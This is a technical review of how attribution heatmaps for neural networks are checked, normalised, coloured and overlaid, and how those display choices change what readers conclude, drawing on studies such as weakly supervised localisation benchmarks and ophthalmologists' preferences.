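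Low similarity doesn't prove quality either, because pure noise scores almost perfectly. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on the randomisation test, yet they were better than gradient methods at finding regions that lowered the network's score when blurred. Binder and colleagues recommended using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, also treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

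The result of a sanity check can also depend on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be right for a trained network and unsurprising for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, removed this ambiguity by adding shapes to some digits and training one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of the two determining the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object and produced visibly different maps for a random network. They therefore think its earlier failure may have come from the choice of task.

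Other researchers measured the influence of the image more directly. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, whatever the network's parameters. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a paper on models of the Earth system, compares the attributions of a trained model with those of randomised ones, and compares both with the input. This can show whether two maps look alike only because both resemble the input.

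The choice of similarity measure matters as well, especially for maps without negative values. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, even though the correlation between the ranks of its patches had turned negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and it can't fall below 0 if neither list has negative values. Two unrelated maps of normally distributed noise have a cosine similarity near 0, but taking absolute values raises it to about 0.64. For unrelated maps whose values are all positive, with a standard deviation of a fifth of their mean, it reaches 0.96.

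Rank correlation can mislead in the same direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network and got a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 for one method, but a measure of local structure gave only 0.45 to 0.56. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed avoiding similarity measures altogether. One of its two repaired tests measures how much more complex a map becomes after full randomisation, and the other reduces the influence of noise by sampling.

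Even a suitable measure describes only the map. *Playing the network backward* (2026) traced how attribution travels through a network and found that these paths changed as soon as the top layer was randomised, but some methods' maps kept their structure even under full randomisation. Across images, map similarity was almost unrelated to path similarity, with correlations no stronger than 0.19.

Dropping negative values does not always make a method fail a randomisation test. Grad-CAM removes them by definition, but in *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on crop diseases, its correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 after the final classifier was randomised and to between 0.15 and 0.18 after the middle and early layers were. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, stayed at 0.75 and 0.81 after the first two steps and dropped only when the randomisation reached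 earlier layers.

Recent papers still handle signs differently. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports an "absolute rank correlation" for its randomisation test. This could mean the correlation between absolute attributions or the absolute value of the correlation, and under the second reading a completely reversed map would score the same as an identical one. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, scored positive and negative attributions separately for each layer of tissue. It then tested whether higher positive scores went with higher odds of the condition and higher negative scores with lower odds, which would have been impossible with absolute values.

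### Symmetric ranges for signed data

A figure that keeps the signs also needs a colour scale that shows them correctly. Min–max normalisation puts zero at the neutral middle of a diverging colour map only if the two extremes are equally far from it. If the values run from $-m$ to $M$, zero lands at

$$\frac{m}{m+M}.$$

In Zennit's blue-white-red example, that is one third. A symmetric range instead uses the largest absolute value as the limit on both sides, so it runs from −1.0 to 1.0.

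| Value | Min–max range, −0.5 to 1.0 | Symmetric range, −1.0 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Full blue | Half-strength blue |
| 0 | Pale blue | White |
| 0.25 | White | Pale red |
| 1.0 | Full red | Full red |

Min–max normalisation tints areas with no attribution and makes positive values below 0.25 look negative. It also makes the strongest negative value look as strong as the strongest positive one, although its magnitude is half as large. The symmetric range corrects all three errors.

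Zennit's documentation recommends the symmetric range for signed attributions, but Zennit does not use it by default. The default colour map is blue-white-red and the default range runs from the minimum to the maximum, so anyone who plots signed data with the default settings gets the shifted version. Setting the lower limit to 0 also removes the signs, even without an explicit absolute value, because every negative value becomes 0.

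A symmetric range can make the weaker sign hard to see when the data are lopsided. If the values run from −0.02 to 1.0, the strongest negative attribution is drawn at 2% of full blue, which is practically white. The proportions are right, but a reader could miss that there was any evidence against the class. Stretching the negative side separately would make that evidence visible, but it would also make −0.02 look as strong as 1.0.

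## Can heatmaps be compared when each has its own scale?

Figures often show several heatmaps side by side, and readers compare their brightness, which is only meaningful if the maps share the same limits. Many figures scale each map separately. Using a symmetric range centres each map's scale on zero, but it doesn't make the limits match across maps.

Two formulas are common. Max normalisation divides every value in a map $F$ by the largest:

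$$F' = \frac{F}{\max(F)}.$$

Min–max normalisation first subtracts the smallest value:

$$F' = \frac{F - \min(F)}{\max(F) - \min(F)}.$$

Suppose the attributions run from 0 to 0.9 in one map and from 0 to 0.009 in another. Both formulas give each map a peak of 1, so the maps look equally bright although one is a hundred times stronger. With a shared upper limit of 0.9, the weaker map's brightest pixel would be about 3 out of 255, which is practically black.

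The shift of zero under min–max normalisation also matters on a black-to-white scale. If the values run from −5 to 1, zero becomes 5/6, so every pixel with no attribution appears at 83% brightness and an irrelevant background looks important. Max normalisation keeps zero at 0 and negative values below it, and plotting software usually gives those negative values the lowest colour. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) lists both formulas for class activation maps, but its version of max normalisation sets negative values to zero first.

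### A test on object localisation

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much the choice of normalisation matters. In weakly supervised localisation, a network learns only from class labels, such as the species of a bird, and researchers then use its class activation map to find the object. They normalise the map, keep the region above a threshold, and draw a box around it. The box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with one drawn by a person.

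For a single image, the choice between the two formulas would not matter. Both preserve the order of the values, so a suitable threshold could select the same region under either. The problem is that researchers apply one threshold to a whole dataset. A threshold $\tau$ on a min–max normalised map corresponds to an original value of

$$\min(F) + \tau\,(\max(F) - \min(F)).$$

With $\tau = 0.3$, the cut-off under min-max normalisation is 0.05 for a map that runs from −0.1 to 0.4, but −0.16 for one that runs from −0.4 to 0.4. In the second map, mildly negative values therefore count as part of the object. Under max normalisation, the cut-off is 0.12 for both maps.

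Kim and colleagues tested four normalisations. Besides max and min–max, they included PaS, an existing variant of min–max that replaces the maximum with a high percentile, and their own proposal, IVR, which replaces the minimum with a percentile:

$$F' = \frac{F - P_p(F)}{\max(F - P_p(F))},$$

where $P_p(F)$ is the $p$-th percentile of the map. They applied all four to the original CAM and five later training methods that encourage a network to respond to the whole object instead of its most distinctive part. They used three network designs and three datasets: CUB (200 species of bird), ImageNet and OpenImages. For CUB and ImageNet, the score averages the accuracy at three required degrees of overlap. For OpenImages, it compares the map with the object's outline pixel by pixel.

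The table gives the scores in per cent, averaged over the three networks. The last three rows average those figures over the six methods.

| | Min–max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, birds | 61.1 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| HaS, birds | 60.6 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 67.9 |
| ACoL, birds | 60.0 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| SPG, birds | 57.5 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 61.7 |
| ADL, birds | 61.1 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
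| CutMix, birds | 60.8 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 66.8 |
| All six, birds | 60.2 | 62.4 | 59.0 | 64.4 |
| All six, ImageNet | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| All six, OpenImages | 58.2 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 58.9 |

On the bird images, switching from min–max to IVR raised the average score by 4.2 points, more than the 3.6-point gap between the best and worst methods under min–max. The effect was smaller on the other two datasets, and max normalisation did best on OpenImages. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the minimum, which varied less there relative to the maximum.

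The choice of normalisation also changed which method looked better. An earlier benchmark, which applied min–max normalisation to every method, had concluded that none of the later methods clearly improved on CAM. On the bird images, HaS scores 0.6 points below CAM under min–max, but 3 points above it under max normalisation and 3.6 under IVR. In Kim and colleagues' table, only HaS and CutMix beat CAM on birds under IVR, and only HaS, CutMix and ADL do under max normalisation, which doesn't support their claim that all the later methods improve on CAM for birds.

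Some maps contain a small spot with an exceptionally low value, which appears black in the picture. Min–max normalisation subtracts that value, which brightens everything else, and the box may grow to cover the whole image. In one set of bird maps, almost every image with a minimum below −0.07 failed under this normalisation.

This is stronger evidence than a pair of pictures because nobody had to judge which map looked better. People had marked the correct boxes independently of the maps, and the scores cover thousands of test images. Kim and colleagues also searched for the best threshold separately for each normalisation, so a threshold that happened to suit one of them can't explain the result. However, IVR had an advantage because they chose its percentile for each dataset and network using separate images with known object locations. The best values for birds were as high as the 60th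 percentile. Max normalisation has no such setting, so its gains over min–max come from a fairer comparison.

Those gains depend on how the maps are made. Negative weight clamping sets the classifier's negative weights to zero before computing the map, which removes many of the low values. With clamping, min–max slightly beat max normalisation for HaS on birds (75.3% to 74.9%) and was the best of the four on OpenImages.

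A more accurate box is not necessarily a more faithful explanation. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, object that localisation tests assume the network relies only on the object, not its surroundings. The experiment shows that normalisation can change a measured conclusion, but it does not show which normalisation best represents the network's reasoning.

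Later papers have not settled on one procedure. *Constrained Sampling for Class-Agnostic Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) compares its method with baseline scores for birds of 61.1 for CAM, 60.6 for HaS, 60.0 for ACoL and 57.5 for SPG. These match the min–max column, and all four methods score higher under IVR. The paper's own method scores 90.9, so higher baseline scores would shrink its lead without reversing it, but a 3-point lead could disappear.

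*Region-CAM* (2025) sets its threshold at 35% of the maximum activation, which it calls common practice, and acknowledges that the threshold affects its results. For unshifted maps, this is the same as max normalisation with a threshold of 0.35. Unlike Kim and colleagues' procedure, it does not search for the best threshold for each method.

### A shared scale across images

Separate scales prevent comparisons of magnitude between images, and a shared scale restores them. In a study of damaged barley grains, Tětková and colleagues argued that a single method's magnitudes should be comparable across images.

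They illustrated the choice by drawing one explanation four times, with a different limit each time: its own maximum, the maximum over a set of explanations, its own 99th percentile, and the 99th percentile over the set. These limits can be far apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pixel has an attribution of 0.05.

| Limit | Value of the limit | Pixel's colour strength |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of this map | 0.2 | 25% |
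| Maximum over the set | 1.0 | 5% |
| 99th percentile of this map | 0.1 | 50% |
| 99th percentile over the set | 0.4 | 13% |

The same pixel can therefore look ten times as strong in one version as in another. Tětková and colleagues chose the 99th percentile across the set to reduce the effect of outliers. Their illustration shows this difference for one grain, but they did not measure whether it changes what people conclude.

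*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept appears in an image, compared per-image min–max normalisation with scaling to limits estimated for each concept from a separate set of examples. The test used 200 images that contained a particular tag and 200 images of the same class that did not. Per-image scaling could look competitive on the images with the tag, but it substantially increased the activation on those without it. This follows from the min–max formula, which gives every map a peak of 1 even when the concept is absent.

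Li and colleagues found similar problems in networks that classify photographs. In one example, the map for the class "dog" was brighter on a picture of a cat than on a correctly classified dog. They replaced per-image scaling with a common intensity scale based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values across a whole dataset. In an example with house finches, the maps on the common scale dimmed as the network's confidence fell, while the maps from existing methods did not.

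To test this more widely, they added up the values in each map and correlated the total with the network's score for the class. They did this for four versions of Grad-CAM on eight datasets, including photographs, digits, X-rays and ultrasound images. The correlation rose in 30 of the 32 comparisons. For standard Grad-CAM, it went from 0.892 to 0.999 on ImageNet and from 0.532 to 1.000 on ultrasound. It stayed at 0.292 for Grad-CAM++ on X-rays and fell from −0.678 to −0.811 for standard Grad-CAM on handwritten digits.

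Even with a separate scale for each map, standard Grad-CAM had a correlation with the score of between 0.53 and 0.95 in seven of the eight datasets. A rescaled map's total no longer reflects the original magnitude, but it still reflects how widely the activation is spread.

The improvement also cannot be credited to the shared limits alone, because Li and colleagues changed two other things at the same time. They kept the negative values, which standard Grad-CAM discards, and passed all values through an S-shaped curve (a hyperbolic tangent) instead of a straight line.

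Some of the near-perfect correlations follow from arithmetic. Many image networks, including the ResNets in this study, average each feature over the image and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. In these networks, the values of an unscaled class activation map add up to the class score, apart from constants. Dividing each map by its own maximum breaks this relationship, and a common scale largely restores it. A correlation of 0.999 therefore shows that the heatmap again contains information about the score, but not that it highlights the right regions.

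A shared scale is only useful if the original magnitudes mean the same thing in each heatmap. This assumption is easiest to defend for methods whose attributions add up to a difference in score. It is harder to defend for plain gradients, which can be tiny even where the network relies heavily on a feature, so the heatmap would look dark on a shared scale.

### Comparing methods

Comparing attribution methods raises a further problem because the methods do not use the same units. Tětková and colleagues plotted each method's values for one image and found that the scales differed. A shared numerical limit could make one method's heatmap look blank just because its values are smaller. Researchers therefore usually scale each method separately, and have to decide whether to use the same procedure for all of them.

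In *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, Mey and Neufeld (2022) trained networks to detect faults in rotating machines from vibrations and compared Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and LIME, which replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes. They scaled all the results to 0–1. For Grad-CAM and LIME they used a linear colour scale capped at the 95th percentile, but for LRP they used a logarithmic one, which they said was necessary to reduce image noise.

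One test used artificial vibrations, so the differences between the classes were known. Both classes contained a wave of rising frequency, but in one class its peaks were cut off, which added further frequencies. Both classes also contained two waves of constant frequency, so a good explanation should not highlight them. Grad-CAM's maps did not highlight them, but LRP's did.

This apparent fault in LRP could also be an effect of the logarithmic scale. Suppose the constant waves have 1% of the maximum attribution. On a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, they appear halfway up the colour range. On a linear scale capped at half the maximum, they appear 2% of the way up. Mey and Neufeld wrote that the highlighting might come either from the logarithmic scale or from a tendency of LRP to enhance weak features. Drawing all three methods on both scales would have helped separate the two explanations.

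The same doubt applies to their results on a real motor with an imbalance. They found that LRP's maps for the balanced and unbalanced motor looked more alike than Grad-CAM's, and that in one version LRP seemed to treat no part of the input as irrelevant. A logarithmic scale makes both impressions more likely. Neither scale reverses the order of values, so a reader can still trust which frequencies were brightest within each map, except where values above the cap are tied.

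Singla and colleagues drew every method's maps with the same procedure "for fair comparison", capping each map at its own 99th percentile. Readers can compare where each method's largest values fall and how quickly the values decline, but not their signs, which the procedure removes, or their absolute magnitudes. The cap also removes more detail from more concentrated maps.

Separate scales can also make two methods look identical when their numbers differ. Singla and colleagues proved that, for a confident network with many classes, two versions of their method give nearly the same attributions apart from a constant factor. They treated the versions as equivalent in this case because multiplying by a constant does not change the picture. That is true when each map has its own scale, but on a shared scale the version with the larger values would look brighter.

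| Scaling | Conclusions it supports | Conclusions it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Each image by its own limits | Where the strongest values lie in each image | Which image has stronger attributions |
| One method, shared limits across images | Which image has stronger attributions, if the units are comparable | That a dark map contains no pattern |
| Several methods, same procedure, separate limits | Where each method places its strongest values | Which method gives larger attributions |
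| Several methods, different procedures | The order of values within each map, apart from ties | Which method is noisier, more selective or higher in contrast |

### When separate scales are useful

Separate scales keep weak maps legible. The map that peaks at 0.009 may contain a clear pattern, which a shared limit of 0.9 would hide. Someone who only wants to know which parts of that image a network used needs a scale fitted to that map.

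Bertoldo and Arrustico (2023), in *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images*, used two scales for two purposes. Their model learns what normal products, such as undamaged hazelnuts, look like and gives each pixel an anomaly score. The score is a sum of many components, and each component can be drawn as its own heatmap. Both scales run from zero to a 99th percentile, but the percentile is calculated from different values for each scale.

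The per-component scale has a separate upper limit for each component, shared by all images in the training or test set. Bertoldo and Arrustico used it to look for faults in components that were poor at finding defects. They saw bright strips along the edges and corners of the images, whatever the images showed, and suspected the strips came from how the network pads image borders.

The cross-component scale has one upper limit for all components. It was used for the components that were best at finding defects, to see how these combined. Up to that limit, and as far as the colours allow, a component that looks twice as bright contributes twice as much to the score. Several components were bright on the real defects, while their false alarms fell in different places and faded in the total.

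Even a limit shared across images depends on which images are used to set it. One component had an upper limit of about 12 on the normal training images and about 35 on the test images with defects, so a value of 12 would appear at full strength in the first set but at about a third of full strength in the second. The component's corner artefacts were obvious on the normal images and practically disappeared on the defective ones. Bertoldo and Arrustico explained that the component responded much more strongly to the defects, and pointed out the change of scale.

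The maintainers of InterpretML, a library for interpretable models, moved from separate scales to a shared one because of how people read the plots. Some of its models add up the effects of individual features and pairs of features, and the library draws each pair's effect as a heatmap. A user, bverhoeff, began the discussion in *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps* by complaining that the shared range left little contrast in these plots and suggesting that each have its own range.

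The maintainers replied that early versions had used separate scales. They had noticed that many users overestimated the importance of the pairs when every plot had bright colours. Some spent a lot of time interpreting marginal differences, such as ±0.05. The colour scale showed the magnitudes, but the maintainers said these were easy to miss. This is an informal observation rather than an experiment, but the maintainers had seen users work with separate scales.

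They also conceded that the shared range might be too aggressive, because the user's example showed that it could hide real detail. As a compromise, they suggested one fixed range for individual features and another for all pairs, so that important pairs would stand out from unimportant ones even though single features have larger effects. When bverhoeff tried this, the range for pairs was at first wider than the range for single features, because the code added the estimated errors to the values before finding the extremes. Leaving out the errors for the pairs gave slightly more contrast, and bverhoeff was satisfied with this.

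## How does the choice of colours alter what is seen?

Readers judge how far apart two values are by how different their colours look. A colour map is therefore a display transform too. It can make some differences look larger and others smaller, even if every earlier step was linear.

### Lightness and perceptual uniformity

Lightness is how light or dark a colour looks. CIELAB, a standard system for describing colours by their appearance, measures it from 0 (black) to 100 (white). For all but the darkest colours, the formula is

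$$L^* = 116\,Y^{1/3} - 16,$$

where $Y$ is the colour's luminance (its light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity) as a share of white's. Lightness can differ greatly from what graphics software calls brightness. *Ten simple rules to colorize biological data visualization* gives the example of pure blue and pure yellow, which both have 100% brightness in HSV, a common way of specifying colours. Their lightnesses are 32 and 97.

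A colour map is perceptually uniform if equal steps in value look equally large. *Color Maker* (2024), which presents a tool for designing accessible colour maps, measures how far a map departs from uniformity. It samples colours at equal steps, calculates the perceived difference between each pair of neighbours, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by their mean, so a perfectly uniform map scores 0.

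The table compares jet, a widely used rainbow map, with viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to yellow and was designed to be uniform. The lightness values follow from Matplotlib's definitions of the two maps.

| Value | Colour in jet | Lightness in jet | Lightness in viridis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dark blue | 13 | 15 |
| 0.125 | Blue | 32 | 26 |
| 0.25 | Light blue | 55 | 36 |
| 0.375 | Cyan | 90 | 45 |
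| 0.5 | Light green | 90 | 55 |
| 0.625 | Yellow | 95 | 63 |
| 0.75 | Orange | 72 | 73 |
| 0.875 | Red | 54 | 82 |
| 1 | Dark red | 25 | 91 |

In viridis, each step adds between 8 and 11 points of lightness. In jet, lightness jumps by 35 points between 0.25 and 0.375, then stays constant up to 0.5. A smooth rise in attribution therefore seems to have an edge where light blue turns to cyan, followed by a flat area where only the hue changes. *Color Maker*'s measure, applied to the lightness steps alone, gives about 0.07 for viridis and 0.62 for jet.

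Jet also obscures the order of the values. Its lightest colour, yellow, represents a middling value, and the colour for the maximum is darker than the colour for 0.125. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) attributes this problem to the reversals in lightness that any rainbow colour map needs, which can confuse viewers about which colours represent higher values.

Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, measured the distortion by adding up the perceived differences along each colour map and comparing the running total with the straight line that a uniform map would give. For jet, the gap exceeded 7% of the displayed range, so a value can appear that far from its true position.

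Changes in hue cannot fully make up for a lack of change in lightness. Kovesi (2016), in *How to Design Good Colour Maps*, warned that CIELAB is designed to be uniform only for very coarse patterns, and that evenly spaced steps in lightness matter most for resolving fine structure. He found that flat spots in some colour maps can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data range. This matters for pixel-level heatmaps, which consist mostly of fine structure.

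A perceptually uniform colour map preserves differences between values but not their ratios. Viridis gives 0.25 a lightness of 36 and 0.5 a lightness of 55, so 0.5 does not look twice as light. The uniformity also applies only to the values passed to the colour map, after any earlier transform. Mey and Neufeld chose viridis for their vibration heatmaps partly because it is uniform, but on their logarithmic maps equal steps in colour represented equal ratios between attributions, not equal differences.

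The best map also depends on the data. Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, evaluated colour maps together with the data they display. If $v(x)$ is the value at position $x$, the change in lightness across the picture is

$$\frac{dL^*}{dx} = \frac{dL^*}{dv}\cdot\frac{dv}{dx}.$$

What a viewer sees depends on both the colour map and the data, so a map's behaviour matters only at the values that occur in the data. For a synthetic noise pattern and an ocean temperature field, both with most values in a narrow range, the ranking of colour maps differed substantially from the ranking that ignored the data.

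Attributions are usually skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. If nearly all the pixels in a heatmap lie below 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, viridis spreads them over 11 points of lightness, while jet spreads them over 19. Jet may therefore reveal more of the weak values, despite its other faults. Clipping the largest values would let viridis use more of its lightness range for the weak ones, without adding false edges.

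### Why a linear grey scale is not neutral

Even with a plain black-to-white scale, a standard screen does not emit light in proportion to the brightness level stored in the image file. It raises the level to the power of roughly 2.2, so level 128, about half the maximum, produces only 22% of the light of white. The eye's response is nonlinear in the opposite direction, which the lightness formula models with a cube root, so level 128 has a lightness of 54 out of 100.

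The two effects roughly cancel out, so evenly spaced levels look fairly even, though the cancellation is poorest near black. The table uses the attributions from the earlier worked example and adds an alternative in which the light itself is proportional to the attribution.

| Attribution | Level in file | Light emitted, share of white | Lightness | Lightness if light is proportional to attribution |
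|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 255 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 3.3% | 21 | 52 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.3% | 3 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 9 |

A pixel with an attribution of 0.04, such as the fireboat pixel with 1/25 of the largest attribution, emits 0.3% as much light as a white pixel. Reflections of the room on the screen can easily hide light this faint.

The last column applies if software calculates amounts of light and converts them to file levels only at the end, as some rendering software does. It then stores an attribution of 0.20 as level 124 instead of 51, close to the 114 that a square root would give. A picture made either way could carry the caption "linear brightness", but the one with the converted levels shows weak values much more clearly.

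### What experiments on colour maps found

In the best-known experiment on rainbow maps, Borkin, Gajos and colleagues showed 21 medical students simulations of blood flow in real patients' coronary arteries (*Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, 2011). The students had to mark every region where the blood exerts low friction on the artery wall, a warning sign for heart disease. Each student saw the arteries both as a rotatable 3D model and as a flat diagram. About half saw them in rainbow colours and the rest in a diverging map from red to black. Specialists prepared the answer keys.

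Students with the diverging map found about 47% more of the regions in the flat diagrams and 82% more in the 3D models than students with the rainbow map. The whole study produced only six false alarms, so the diverging-map group had not just marked more of everything. Colour had no significant effect on the students' confidence, which means those using the rainbow map did not notice how much they were missing.

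Harvard's *A better view of heart disease* (2011) reported that the new display raised accuracy from 39% to 91%, but that comparison changes both the colours and the layout. Combining it with the two relative gains gives approximate values for all four conditions.

| | Rainbow | Diverging |
|---|---|---|
| 3D model | 39% | About 71% |
| Flat diagram | About 62% | 91% |

Colour alone therefore accounts for a gain of roughly 30 percentage points in either layout. But the experiment does not show that uniformity caused the gain, because the diverging map also reserved red for the regions the students were looking for. Doctors interviewed beforehand had said that red catches the eye and suggested reversing the rainbow so that low values would be red, but Borkin and colleagues did not test this.

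Other tasks have produced mixed results. *Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020) cites Liu and Heer, who found jet generally inaccurate for judging how far apart colours were on the scale. It also cites a study in which climate scientists estimated average values better with a sequential map, but the rainbow was more useful for estimating how much values varied. Rainbows can also help people read exact values. *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps* (2020) describes experiments by Pizer in which this task was error-prone when colours varied along only one perceptual dimension, such as lightness.

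In an experiment by Reda and Szafir, participants saw four coloured fields, three sampled from one statistical model and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were most accurate with rainbow maps, and accuracy rose with the number of distinctly nameable colours in a map. A second experiment found no evidence that such maps made people see differences that were not there.

In *Rainbow Colormaps*, Reda then tested whether this benefit has a drawback. Each trial showed six fields, two of which differed from the other four, one in its overall distribution and the other in its arrangement of small, faint shapes. Participants could choose only one field. The analysis covered 68 people, who each did nine trials with each of four colour maps.

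| Colour map | Nameable colours | Correct answers that chose the overall difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hue blue | 2 | 50.2% |
| Viridis | 4 | 59.6% |
| Diverging blue-orange | 6 | 77.8% |
| Jet | 6 | 87.2% |

The more colourful maps drew attention to the overall pattern and away from local detail. Participants could give only one answer, so the detail may still have been visible in jet even though they usually responded to the overall pattern instead. They also found one of the two odd images more often with the colourful maps.

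These four maps differ in lightness as well as hue, so Reda repeated the test with three versions of a map that have nearly the same steady rise in lightness but different numbers of hues. Among correct answers, the share that chose the overall difference rose from about half with the fewest hues to 69% and then 78.7% as hues were added. The number of hues can therefore change which features people notice, even when lightness rises evenly.

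In a third experiment, people could switch between the blue and blue-orange maps while looking for a single odd image. Those who switched often were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for those who rarely or never did. Participants chose whether to switch, and frequent switchers also spent longer on each trial, so effort may explain some of the gap.

For heatmaps, these results suggest matching the colours to the question. Someone asking which half of a photograph a model relied on may do well with a colourful map, but someone looking for tiny haemorrhages in a retina heatmap needs local detail and should probably use a map with few hues and an even lightness ramp.

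That advice is based on studies of arteries and artificial fields, because few studies have tested it directly on model explanations. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, describes only two studies that varied how the maps were drawn. In one, people were more accurate with ordinary heatmaps than with red and blue ones whose colour indicated whether a bone fracture was present or absent. Because the red and blue conveyed extra information, the result does not isolate the effect of colour. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared several ways of drawing heatmaps but used the same colour scale throughout.

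Heatmaps also tend to be more skewed than the data in these experiments, and readers often view them on top of a photograph. The general findings on lightness and hue should still apply, but a specific figure such as Borkin and colleagues' 47% may not.

### Readers with colour-vision deficiency

Crameri and colleagues estimate that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women worldwide have a colour-vision deficiency. At that rate, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of three male reviewers is affected. The most common forms make red and green hard to tell apart. A diverging colour map that uses red and green of similar lightness for positive and negative values can therefore hide the sign from these readers, even if its range is centred on zero.

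Viridis changes steadily in lightness, which gives readers a second cue that does not depend on hue. It therefore remains readable in greyscale print and with all three common forms of colour-vision deficiency. In jet, the values 0.25 and 0.875 become almost the same grey when printed in greyscale. Cividis, a uniform map from blue to yellow, is designed to look nearly the same to people with and without a red–green deficiency.

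Diverging colour maps get lighter or darker in both directions from zero, so lightness does not reliably show whether a value is positive or negative. A greyscale print of a red and blue heatmap therefore loses most of the information about sign. Pure blue is also darker than pure red, with a lightness of 32 compared with 53. On a white background, a negative attribution in blue therefore stands out more than a positive one of the same size in red.

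Borkin and colleagues tested their participants' colour vision, as did Reda, who admitted only those who passed. The benefits Reda found for colourful maps may not extend to readers who cannot distinguish the colours.

### Overlays and transparency

Laying a heatmap over a photograph shows which object each attribution belongs to, but it also changes the heatmap's colours. At opacity $\alpha$, a heatmap colour $H$ over a photograph colour $B$ becomes $C = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)B$.

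In viridis, an attribution value of 0.5 is a blue-green with a lightness of 55. When it is drawn at 50% opacity over a photograph, its lightness is 27 over black areas and 77 over white ones. On the viridis colour bar, those lightnesses correspond to values of about 0.15 and 0.8. A reader who matches lightness to the bar would see a weak attribution in one place and a strong one in the other, although both values are 0.5.

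Different values can also look identical. In a grey heatmap at 50% opacity, a value of 0.8 over a background of 0.2 gives 0.5, and so does a value of 0.2 over a background of 0.8. At this opacity, the photograph contributes as much as the heatmap, so an edge in the photograph can be mistaken for an edge in the attributions. Lowering the heatmap's opacity makes the photograph clearer but weakens every difference in the heatmap by the same factor.

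Converting the photograph to grey first ensures that any hue comes from the heatmap, but lightness still comes from both. This mixing weakens the main advantage of a map like viridis, which relies on lightness, and may favour maps with more hues. Whether readers judge such overlays better needs testing.

Some tools vary the heatmap's opacity with the attribution value, so that areas without attribution show the untouched photograph. If opacity equals the scaled value and the heatmap is a single colour, the result is proportional, but if the colour also gets stronger with the value, the two effects multiply and add another nonlinear transform. An attribution half the maximum is then drawn in a colour half as strong and at half the opacity, so it changes a black background only a quarter as much as the maximum does.

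Someone who has the photograph and the opacity can reverse ordinary blending with

$$H = \frac{C - (1-\alpha)B}{\alpha},$$

and then look up the value on the colour bar. Rounding errors grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so a faint overlay yields less precise values. If the colour bar is missing, software may be able to help. *Self-Supervised Continuous Colormap Recovery from a 2D Scalar Field Visualization* (2025) presents a method that estimates the colour map from the figure itself. But even a perfectly recovered colour map gives only positions along the scale, and turning these into attributions still requires the limits.

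When a semi-transparent heatmap is laid over a photograph, the colours blend and no longer match a colour bar drawn at full opacity. Drawing the bar over a black strip and a white strip, at the same opacity as the heatmap, would show readers how much a colour can shift. A simpler solution is to place the unblended heatmap next to the photograph, as Zhao and colleagues did in their experiment, so that its colours match the bar.

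## How far do display choices change readers' judgements?

A direct way to test a display choice is to keep a model's explanation fixed, change only the picture, and ask people to judge the result. A few studies have done this with doctors, students and crowdworkers. Some measured which picture people liked, and others what people concluded from the picture.

### Preference and accuracy among doctors

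Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare displays of the same attributions over retina photographs. Two of the five doctors judged each image. Each doctor first graded the diabetic retinopathy without any heatmap, then saw two displays side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. Doctors could also tick reasons, such as that one display had missed important features.

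One comparison tested the plain linear map against a map clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles on 87 images. Clipping makes more of the attribution visible, but the doctors preferred the plain map about twice as often as the clipped one. They complained about missing important features more often with the plain maps, and about irrelevant highlights more often with the clipped maps. In the third of cases where they preferred the clipped map, it was largely because the plain map missed important features. The doctors saw little value in showing more once a map showed the essential features, and Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that their clipping had probably been too aggressive.

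The retina photograph with the notch, which the paper uses to illustrate the benefits of clipping, was one of the exceptions. Both doctors who judged it chose the clipped version.

The other comparison used 51 images to compare the clipped map with outlines of the most important regions. Doctors preferred the outlines about 2 to 1, although the outlines missed features more often. In 31 of the 36 cases where a doctor did not prefer the outlines, missed features were among the reasons. The step that removes stray specks before the outlines are drawn may also have removed small signs of disease. The study did not compare outlines with plain maps, so it does not establish which of the three displays doctors like best.

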